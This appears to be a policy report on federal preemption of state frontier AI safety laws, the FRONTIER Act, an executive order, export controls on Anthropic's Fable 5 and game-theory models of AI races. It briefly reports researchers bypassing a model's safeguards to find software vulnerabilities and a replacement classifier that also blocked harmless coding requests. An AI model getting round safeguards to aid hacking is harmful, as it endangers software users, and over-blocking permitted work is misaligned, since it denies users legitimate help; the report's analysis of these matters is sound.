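These areas cover most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Safety frameworks, model reports and summaries of internal risk are disclosures, and Illinois's audit is an outside assessment. The whistleblower rules should survive preemption because none of the listed areas concerns how a company treats its employees.

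The incident-reporting clause is broader than the rest. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, which limits most of the disclosure and audit clauses to the companies that train them. The incident-reporting clause, however, covers "an AI model" of any size. Federal law might therefore block a state from requiring a developer to report a serious security failure, even if that developer is too small to be a frontier developer under the bill.

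The word "new" creates a bigger problem. It could mean obligations that states adopt after the federal act, which would leave all three existing laws in force. It could also mean obligations beyond those in the federal act. The stricter parts of the existing laws would then be preempted, but a state could still enforce a duty identical to the federal one. The ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, supports the second reading, since states enforce old laws too. The Illinois audit would be hard to classify under the first reading, because the state enacted it in 2026 but the duty starts in 2028.

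The sponsors clearly wanted to displace the existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names all three. A court might consider that summary, but judges usually give far more weight to the statute's text. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new" or by naming the three laws in the bill.

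Section 9(b) would also leave room for some rules much stricter than any state has adopted, such as a minimum security standard for model weights or a flat ban, like SB 1047's, on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Neither is a disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. A developer could still argue that such a law obstructs the federal scheme, which would give the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend a dangerous model. But the bill makes that power exclusive only among federal officials. States could therefore arguably still ban a release even if they could no longer require a safety document.

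The two bills would affect other state AI laws very differently. The table gives Bullock's view of the functional test where he offers one. The other entries are the most natural readings of the bills' texts.

| State law | June draft, facial test | June draft, functional test | FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Mostly fall | Mostly fall | Mostly fall, unless "new" protects existing laws |
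| California's AB 2013, on training data | Uncertain | Almost certainly falls | Survives |
| Texas's TRAIGA, which bans developing certain harmful systems | Bans on development fall | Bans on development fall | Probably survives |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Uncertain | Almost certainly falls | Probably survives |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Probably survive | Some almost certainly fall | Probably survive |
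| Child-safety chatbot laws, such as Idaho's | Probably survive | Could fall if compliance requires retraining | Survive |

The July bill is harsher on the states in one respect. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, but the preemption in section 9 of the July bill would last until Congress repealed it. Keith reports that at a panel on December 1, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised the FRONTIER Act for a three-year preemption and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit is from the June draft.

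### Trahan's federal floor

On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published an outline that turns section 9(b) into floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

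If federal law set only a floor, someone would have to decide whether a state's law was more protective, which can be hard when each law is stricter on a different point. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. If the federal deadline were 15 days, as in the June draft, New York's rule would be stricter on timing. But the FRONTIER Act counts any theft of a frontier model's weights as an incident, while New York counts it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

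Comparing the laws as a whole could preserve or displace all of New York's law. Comparing them provision by provision would keep the shorter deadline and add the broader federal definition, which seems closer to the purpose of a floor. Federal health-privacy rules already work roughly this way, leaving "more stringent" state privacy provisions in force and defining that phrase. Without a similar definition, developers could spend years in court over which parts of each state law still apply.

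### What the executive order can do

Trump's December order, Executive Order 14365, tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws. It told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and made states that have them ineligible for some broadband money. It asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws, and it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

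Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is right, but the order's defenders can reply that it mostly tells officials to use powers they already have. The strength of each measure in the order therefore depends on the existing law that supports it.

The task force has the strongest legal basis, because the federal government may sue a state whose law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down most of the provisions that the Justice Department had challenged in a state immigration law. But in that case the department could rely on detailed federal immigration statutes. No comparable statute covers frontier AI, so a preemption suit against SB 53 would have little legal support.

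The task force could use constitutional arguments instead. The Commerce Clause argument is weak against modest laws applied to companies that do business in the state. The First Amendment argument is stronger, especially since the Ninth Circuit's November ruling against California's climate-risk reporting requirement. The order anticipated this argument by telling the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. It is less clear that the federal government may sue over a developer's right not to speak when the developer has not sued. Joining a company's lawsuit would be safer.

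The broadband condition puts financial pressure on states but does not preempt their laws. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme in 2021 with about $42 billion to extend internet access. The order targets the programme's "non-deployment" funds, which states may have left after paying for new connections. A state that refused the condition would lose that money but keep its AI law.

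The administration can point out that the BEAD statute gives the Commerce Department some discretion over how states spend leftover funds. The Supreme Court has also allowed conditions on federal grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold a small share of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But Congress wrote that condition itself, and it concerned road safety, which was close to the purpose of the grants. Congress did not make BEAD money depend on a state's AI laws, and an AI developer's safety framework has little to do with rural internet cables. In July 2025, the Senate removed a proposed provision that would have linked broadband money to AI regulation. The removal does not determine what the earlier BEAD statute means, but it makes it harder for the administration to claim that Congress wanted this condition.

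Even a lawful funding condition might not persuade the states that matter most. California's entire BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, only part of which would count as non-deployment money, while its annual budget exceeds $300 billion. A smaller state that had not yet passed a frontier law might be more cautious.

The FTC's theory rests on its power to prohibit deceptive business practices. The order asked the commission to explain when a state law that requires an AI model to alter truthful answers would force a company to deceive its customers. Under this theory, such a law would conflict with federal law and be preempted. According to Broadband Breakfast, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its July policy statement, which applied this reasoning to laws like Colorado's AI Act.

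The argument would work if a state ordered a company to deceive people. But a rule against discriminatory decisions does not necessarily make a model produce false output, and the FTC Act contains no clause that expressly preempts state law. A policy statement is also weaker than a regulation, because it only describes how an agency understands the law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's opinion that its approval of drug labels preempted state lawsuits. Courts would probably treat the FTC's opinion with similar caution. The argument hardly applies to the frontier laws anyway, since none of them requires a developer to change a model's answers.

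The standard the order asked the FCC to consider is closer to SB 53, which is also mainly about reporting and disclosure. The FCC can preempt some state rules that interfere with communications services, but an AI model does not become a communications service just because many people reach it over communications networks.

The FCC's failed attempt to block state net neutrality laws is a bad precedent for using the agency to preempt state AI laws. After repealing its own net neutrality rules, the FCC tried to stop states from adopting theirs. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected the blanket ban because the agency had given up the authority it needed to regulate net neutrality itself. California's net neutrality law then survived a challenge in the Ninth Circuit. If Congress never gave the FCC power over AI safety, the agency would have the same difficulty preempting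 SB 53.

### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave the Justice Department its first chance to test this campaign in court. The act, which had little to do with catastrophic risk, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Executive Order 14365 singled out the act and claimed that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups.

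xAI sued in April 2026, before the act's planned start on June 30. The company argued that Colorado was violating the First Amendment by making it build the state's views on discrimination into its Grok model. Colorado could answer that the act regulated consequential decisions about people, and that a bank does not have a free-speech right to reject loan applicants unlawfully.

The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side and argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The act covered unequal effects as well as deliberate discrimination, but it exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In the department's view, companies would have to consider race and sex to avoid unequal results, while the state openly permitted some unequal treatment. The strongest reply was that the act covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment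 or impact, and that federal employment law has restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects for decades. The exemption also allowed companies to pursue diversity but did not require it.

No court decided who was right. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", while Bullock describes the new duties as less onerous and more business-friendly.

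The administration got much of what it wanted without winning the case. The suits may have hastened the rewrite, but they were not its only cause. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start after failing to agree on changes. The episode also set no precedent that could be used against other states. The equal-protection argument would be little help against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, which contain no provisions on treating people differently by race or sex.

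### A letter to Utah

In Utah the administration acted before there was a law to challenge. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required child-protection plans for popular chatbots and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill cleared a House committee without opposition.

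In a letter dated February 12, 2026, the White House opposed the bill and called it "unfixable". The letter did not legally bind Utah's legislators, but the bill went no further. Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate, while Keith writes that Fiefia withdrew it. Fiefia plans to bring it back in 2027.

Utah's experience suggests that the administration can stop a state law more easily before it passes than afterwards. A few reluctant legislators in one chamber can be enough to block a bill. To remove an existing law, the administration must win in court, persuade the state to repeal it or get a statute through Congress. Stopping a bill is also probably easier in states whose leaders belong to the president's party. New York and Illinois, whose leaders do not, both finished their frontier laws after the executive order.

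### The position in December 2026

SB 53 remains in force, and no court appears to have suspended it or blocked the New York and Illinois laws, whose duties have not yet begun. The prominent federal lawsuits over state AI rules concern Colorado's AI act, since replaced, and California's training-data law, AB 2013. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of a year of federal preemption efforts listed no challenge to a frontier safety law and treated a first court ruling for the task force or the FTC as still to come. A lesser-known suit may exist, and New York's law could prompt a new one when it takes effect on January 1.

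The outgoing Congress has little time left to pass the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as introduced and referred to committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a House vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the session ends in early January, it expires and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The year-end defence bill is the other possible route for preemption. Negotiators were still working on a final version in November, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups 'Urge' Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. The AI proposals that Lau and colleagues describe in those talks concern exports of advanced chips, especially to China, and would not affect state safety laws. Someone could still add a preemption clause, as Republicans tried to do in 2025, but that attempt failed under a Republican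 Congress, and supporters would now need to win new votes weeks before Democrats take over.

In January, Democrats will be able to pass a federal floor through the House without Republican help. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. If President Trump vetoes the bill, an override requires two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes and every Democrat is in favour, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

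Those numbers make a broad floor difficult to enact before January 2029. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors in the House, and Obernolte, the most important of them, has not backed the rewrite. A narrower measure, such as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act from Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, might attract more Republicans. Democrats could also attach a floor to a defence or spending bill, which would force the president to accept the floor or veto the whole bill.

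Trump would presumably sign a ceiling, a federal law that stopped states from regulating frontier developers, but Democrats will control which bills reach a vote. Democratic leaders might let one pass in exchange for strict federal rules. Trahan herself accepted broad preemption in June as part of such a bargain, but she withdrew that offer in her November outline.

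## Would a federal standard govern frontier development better?

Congress could regulate frontier developers without stopping the states from doing so, as it does with the minimum wage. Supporters of a single national rule therefore have to show both that federal rules would be better than state ones and that keeping state rules in force would do harm. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

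### The patchwork

Supporters of a single federal standard often cite the number of state bills. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A witness before the House Judiciary Committee warned that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development. A coalition letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), describes the growing fragmentation of state laws as a threat to national security.

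Few of those bills concerned frontier development, as MultiState's breakdown showed. CCIA also took its figures from a list last updated on July 10, 2025. No governor had signed a frontier safety law by then, so the 131 laws presumably do not include SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

Keith reports that Matt Schruers of CCIA gave a better example of a patchwork at a panel on December 1, 2026, when he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep. That is a real difficulty for social media companies, but it does not arise under the frontier laws.

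The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois differ, but none appears to forbid what another requires. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. A framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy California and Illinois, and the audit Illinois requires breaks no rule in the other two states. The remaining burden is mostly duplication. A developer may have to send the same incident report to three offices and file its ownership details with two states on different schedules. The three attorneys general could also interpret the same phrase differently.

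The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction than as a description of current law. If Michigan and Massachusetts each required audits with their own criteria, a developer might have to pay for several examinations of the same model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that differing state laws usually justify preemption only if the industry also forms a national market in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. Frontier AI plausibly meets that condition, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. But Carnegie thinks the best time for Congress to act is after conflicting laws have begun to multiply, and the growing number of state frontier laws do not yet conflict.

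### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, with $561 billion from extra tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper government contracts.

To estimate the tax revenue, he starts with a forecast by Penn Wharton, a university budget research group, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5 percent, or $659 billion, by 2035. The federal government usually collects about 17.3 percent of GDP, so this would add $114 billion in revenue that year. Smaller gains in the earlier years bring the total to $561 billion.

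But Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, and Wagener credits all of it to preemption. His calculation is correct only if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. Even CCIA claims only that adoption would slow significantly. If state laws prevented a tenth of the gain, the lost revenue would be about $56 billion.

The estimate of contract savings depends on a similar unsupported assumption. Wagener assumes that AI makes a worker 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20 percent, and he multiplies the two to get a 3 percent saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services. That calculation is correct only if an extra 20 percent of the whole workforce starts using AI. If half of the workers already used it, a 20 percent increase would add 10 percent of the workforce, halving the saving.

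Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. There he assumed a larger productivity gain for each worker, 25 percent, but a smaller gain for the economy. Neither estimate measures what any particular state law costs. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, so it has an interest in the answer.

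### Who could run a serious audit system?

A stronger reason for a federal standard is that state offices may be unable to administer a demanding one. Bullock argues that AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Government might then have to intervene heavily, and he thinks only the federal government has the expertise, money and constitutional position to do it. He wants Congress to start now because an agency cannot build that expertise in a few months.

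Bullock's main example is the Illinois audit. The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI auditing is too new to have many, and the act gives no agency express power to write them. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so it has a reason to prefer a firm that won't demand its internal test records over one that will. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble, with only the uncertain threat of lawsuits to restrain them.

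The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license auditors, set minimum requirements for their work and revoke the licences of bad auditors. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the agency. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, large developers would have needed an audit every six months, and CAISI could have ordered another after a serious incident. The Commerce Department could also have set a minimum quality for published frameworks, which would have dealt with documents as thin as xAI's.

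The draft would have reduced the conflict of interest but not removed it, because developers would still have hired their own auditors. American public companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline those accountants. An AI auditor that could lose its licence would likewise have more reason to risk displeasing the developer that hired it.

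Capacity is useful only if officials want to use it. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. The draft was also unclear about what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate, so a developer might have been able to hire an auditor, give it access to records and ignore its advice. At the December panel, Alan Butler of EPIC questioned whether existing federal agencies had the necessary expertise and coordination.

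None of this requires Congress to abolish the Illinois audit. Federal licensing could improve the audit, because developers could use the same licensed auditor to satisfy both laws. Bullock praised the draft's safety provisions but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it preempted too much.

### Testing that states cannot do

States cannot do some kinds of safety work, however much they spend. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. Federal agencies, unlike a state emergency office, can have cleared weapons experts test a model in a secure room.

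CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to CSIS. It added the last three as officials became more worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model announced in April 2026 that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The agreements are voluntary, and a worrying test result does not oblige a developer to delay a release.

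The White House briefly considered a stronger measure. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which companies would release future models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed on June 2 kept testing voluntary. Developers may give the government early access to their models, and the National Security Agency leads the evaluation of the models' hacking abilities.

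Export controls are compulsory. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad or gives it to a foreigner in the United States. In AI, the department had used this power almost entirely on chips, but ten days after the voluntary testing order, it applied it to a model.

### The Fable 5 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

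Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any other country or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on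 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic said it had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

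The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some trusted partners, and more than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests.

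The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 users regained access the next day, nineteen days after losing it. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, along with computing power to test them. Anthropic had reasons beyond safety to cooperate. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors might worry about another shutdown.

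Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress had not written to govern the release of AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in his letter. The act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain an item. Lutnick's order went much further than that regulation suggests, because it covered all foreign nationals, regardless of country or purpose.

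It is also doubtful that using a model on Anthropic's servers counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but the weights stay on the servers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

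The department could reply that a foreign company might copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the first model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the export rules, it is not an export to give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a plausible case on different grounds. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.

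No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Washington took Anthropic's frontier model Fable 5 off the market in one evening, which no state could have done. But Anthropic could not have known in advance what standard the model had to meet, and it had no hearing before the order took effect. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the government was responding to a dangerous model or punishing a company it disliked.

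These are good reasons for a federal statute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that without broader safety rules, the department may have no option except to issue private orders to individual companies. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But the episode does not support preemption, because SB 53 was in force throughout and did not obstruct the order.

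### Why keep state authority?

Congress may not pass a federal standard. The three speakers at the December panel disagreed about preemption, but none predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argues that the real alternative to state laws is "essentially zero enduring federal AI law". In its letter, Americans for Prosperity asks for temporary preemption while Congress develops a national framework. That could leave frontier developers with few binding safety duties in the meantime. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Congress does not usually preempt state law without a federal replacement.

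States have also improved on each other's laws quickly. Illinois added a compulsory audit nine months after California enacted SB 53. The June draft in Congress then copied some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word. States are good places to test whether a rule can pass and whether companies can follow it, but worse for testing whether it makes AI safer. When a developer applies the strictest state's rule everywhere, there is no state where it operates without the rule to use for comparison.

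A weak federal law could also last too long. Bullock expects states to pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029, as AI risks become harder to deny, and he fears that broad preemption would lock in a framework designed for 2026. Congress often takes decades to update its laws. It passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 and did not substantially revise the act's rules on industrial chemicals until 2016.

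Supporters of a national rule can answer that states also make mistakes, and that a bad rule in California could affect users in Ohio, who cannot vote there. This objection is stronger against a ban on releasing certain models than against a duty to publish a safety plan, which places little burden on people in Ohio.

The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia would divide authority by type of harm, with states keeping control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government dealing with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Revesz uses the same logic to argue for federal rules on pollution that drifts into other states. Fiefia still plans to bring back his own frontier bill, so he evidently does not think states should wait for Congress.

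His approach would protect some laws that the June draft put in doubt, such as those on children's chatbots. Fraud is harder to assign to either the states or the federal government, because an AI system could steal small sums from thousands of people or cause over $1 billion in losses. The same safeguard might prevent both, so state and federal rules would still overlap.

### Three designs on the same facts

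The Clean Air Act offers a compromise between a floor and a ceiling. It generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California may set stricter ones if the Environmental Protection Agency grants it a waiver. The agency may refuse only on a few grounds listed in the act. Other states may adopt California's standards but may not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

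Suppose Congress required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, but did not require audits. A few years later, after thieves stole a model's weights, California decided to set a minimum security standard. Oregon wanted the same standard, while Michigan wanted a different, stricter one. If the ceiling covered all frontier safety rules, the three designs would produce these results.

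| | Ceiling | Floor | Clean Air Act model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 72-hour deadline | Falls | Survives | Falls unless California adopts it |
| Illinois's annual audit | Falls | Survives | Falls unless California adopts it |
| California's security standard | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed with a federal waiver |
| Oregon's copy of it | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Michigan's different standard | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
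| Sets of rules for developers | One | Federal rules plus any stricter state rules | At most two |
| If federal officials stop enforcing | No state rules to fall back on | States enforce their own laws | States enforce California's standards |

Only the federal ceiling guarantees a single rule, but in this example it would also remove the only compulsory audit. Congress could at least guard against a lapse in federal enforcement by letting states enforce the national rule. The June draft would have let state attorneys general, as well as federal officials, seek court orders to enforce it, though the states could not have strengthened it.

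The Clean Air Act model would fit AI awkwardly because only California could lead, and Illinois has already gone further than California on audits. Waivers are also politically vulnerable. In June 2025, President Trump signed three resolutions cancelling waivers for California's vehicle rules, and the state sued. An administration that opposed state AI laws would have little reason to defend a waiver for such a law.

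A federal floor suits the present laws best, because developers can already obey all three. If states later adopted incompatible audit or security rules, compliance costs could rise sharply. Congress could limit those costs by requiring every state to accept a single incident report form and to let a federally licensed audit satisfy its audit requirements. Butler suggested a similar approach at the December panel. Congress would match the strongest state protections, and ordinary conflict preemption would override any state rule that a company could not obey alongside the federal one.

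## Why would competition undo a safety rule?

The race objection is about the developers that a safety rule doesn't cover. Even a good federal law would have little power over developers abroad, and a state law may also miss some American companies. If a rule slows one company down, its rivals gain on it, so the company has a reason to evade the rule or lobby for its repeal. If the company obeys, a less careful rival may build the dangerous system first.

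Researchers study these race dynamics mainly by using game theory to work out what each side would choose if it pursued its own interests and expected the others to do the same. Such a model can show what would have to be true for racing to be each side's best choice, but it cannot show that AI companies really behave this way.

### A race between two sides

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two companies or countries are each developing a powerful AI system, and each chooses to be Safe or Fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is Fast, it wins 90 percent of the time, but there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that cancels the prize and leaves each side with a loss of D. If both are Fast, the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

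If only one side is Fast, it can expect 81 minus a tenth of D, because it has a nine in ten chance of avoiding disaster and then a nine in ten chance of winning. Its Safe rival can expect 9 minus a tenth of D. If both are Fast, each can expect 40 minus a fifth of D.

| Choices | Payoffs if D = 100 | Payoffs if D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 50 each | 50 each |
| One Fast, one Safe | 71 for Fast, −1 for Safe | 41 for Fast, −31 for Safe |
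| Both Fast | 20 each | −40 each |

When D is 100, Fast is the better choice whatever the other side does. It gets 71 instead of 50 against a Safe rival, and 20 instead of −1 against a Fast one. Both sides therefore choose Fast and get 20, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if both chose Safe. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When D is 400, Safe is always the better choice. It gets 50 instead of 41 against a Safe rival, and −31 instead of −40 against a Fast one. The better choice changes from Fast to Safe at D = 310.

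The race can continue even when both sides expect to lose from it. If D is 250 and both sides choose Fast, each can expect −10. But a side that switched to Safe alone would get −16, so neither switches.

If a law forces one side to be Safe when D is 100, the other side stays Fast. The regulated side's payoff falls from 20 to −1 and its rival's rises from 20 to 71, so the regulated side has a reason to want the law repealed. But the law also cuts the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 10 percent, which benefits everyone who would suffer in a disaster and has no chance of winning the prize. When D is 400, both sides would be Safe even without the law, but it could still protect against a side that underestimates D.

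If a law binds both sides, each gets 50. When D is 100, either side could still gain 21 by secretly going Fast, so the law deters this only if the expected penalty is more than 21. The fines in the state frontier laws are probably far too small.

### More teams, more hostility, more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, which later researchers still cite, of a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

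Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. With no enmity (e = 0), a team does not mind who wins, and at full enmity (e = 1), it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, and how much that helps depends on the maximum capability, µ. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point seldom changes the winner, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, it outweighs any difference in capability between teams.

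In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium is simplest to find when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth the safety level multiplied by e, the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is µ/(e × n), or 1 if that figure is higher. Once the figure is below 1, adding teams or increasing enmity lowers safety.

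Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
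| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing each other's capability can lead teams to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e (up to a maximum of 1). At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes a 70 percent risk of disaster, while one that is a full point ahead takes none. Teams that don't know how their capabilities compare can't lower their safety in response to a close rival.

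More competitors can sometimes lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include regulation in their model, but their scoring rule suggests that a law forcing one team to be completely safe would lower that team's score by up to one point. When µ is 2, one point is half the range of capability, so a team not covered by the law would often win as a result. When µ is 10, the law would usually not change who wins.

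### Does a bigger disaster deter racing?

In the two-sided example, both sides become Safe once the disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this would not happen in a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every kind of human mental work). The argument concerns two sides that are close to deploying such a system, where the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts both equally.

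Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each side 400. The expected cost of disaster is then 80 for each side, whichever one deploys. Because a side faces the same 80 whether it goes first or second, that cost doesn't affect its choice between the two. Going first is better if the system is worth more than 12.5, because 80 percent of 12.5 is 10, the cost of deployment.

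But a side that goes first makes an expected profit only if the system is worth more than 112.5. Between 12.5 and 112.5, it deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the cost of a disaster doubles to 800, the top of the range rises to 212.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore does not deter anyone, and it widens the range in which both sides would be better off if nobody deployed.

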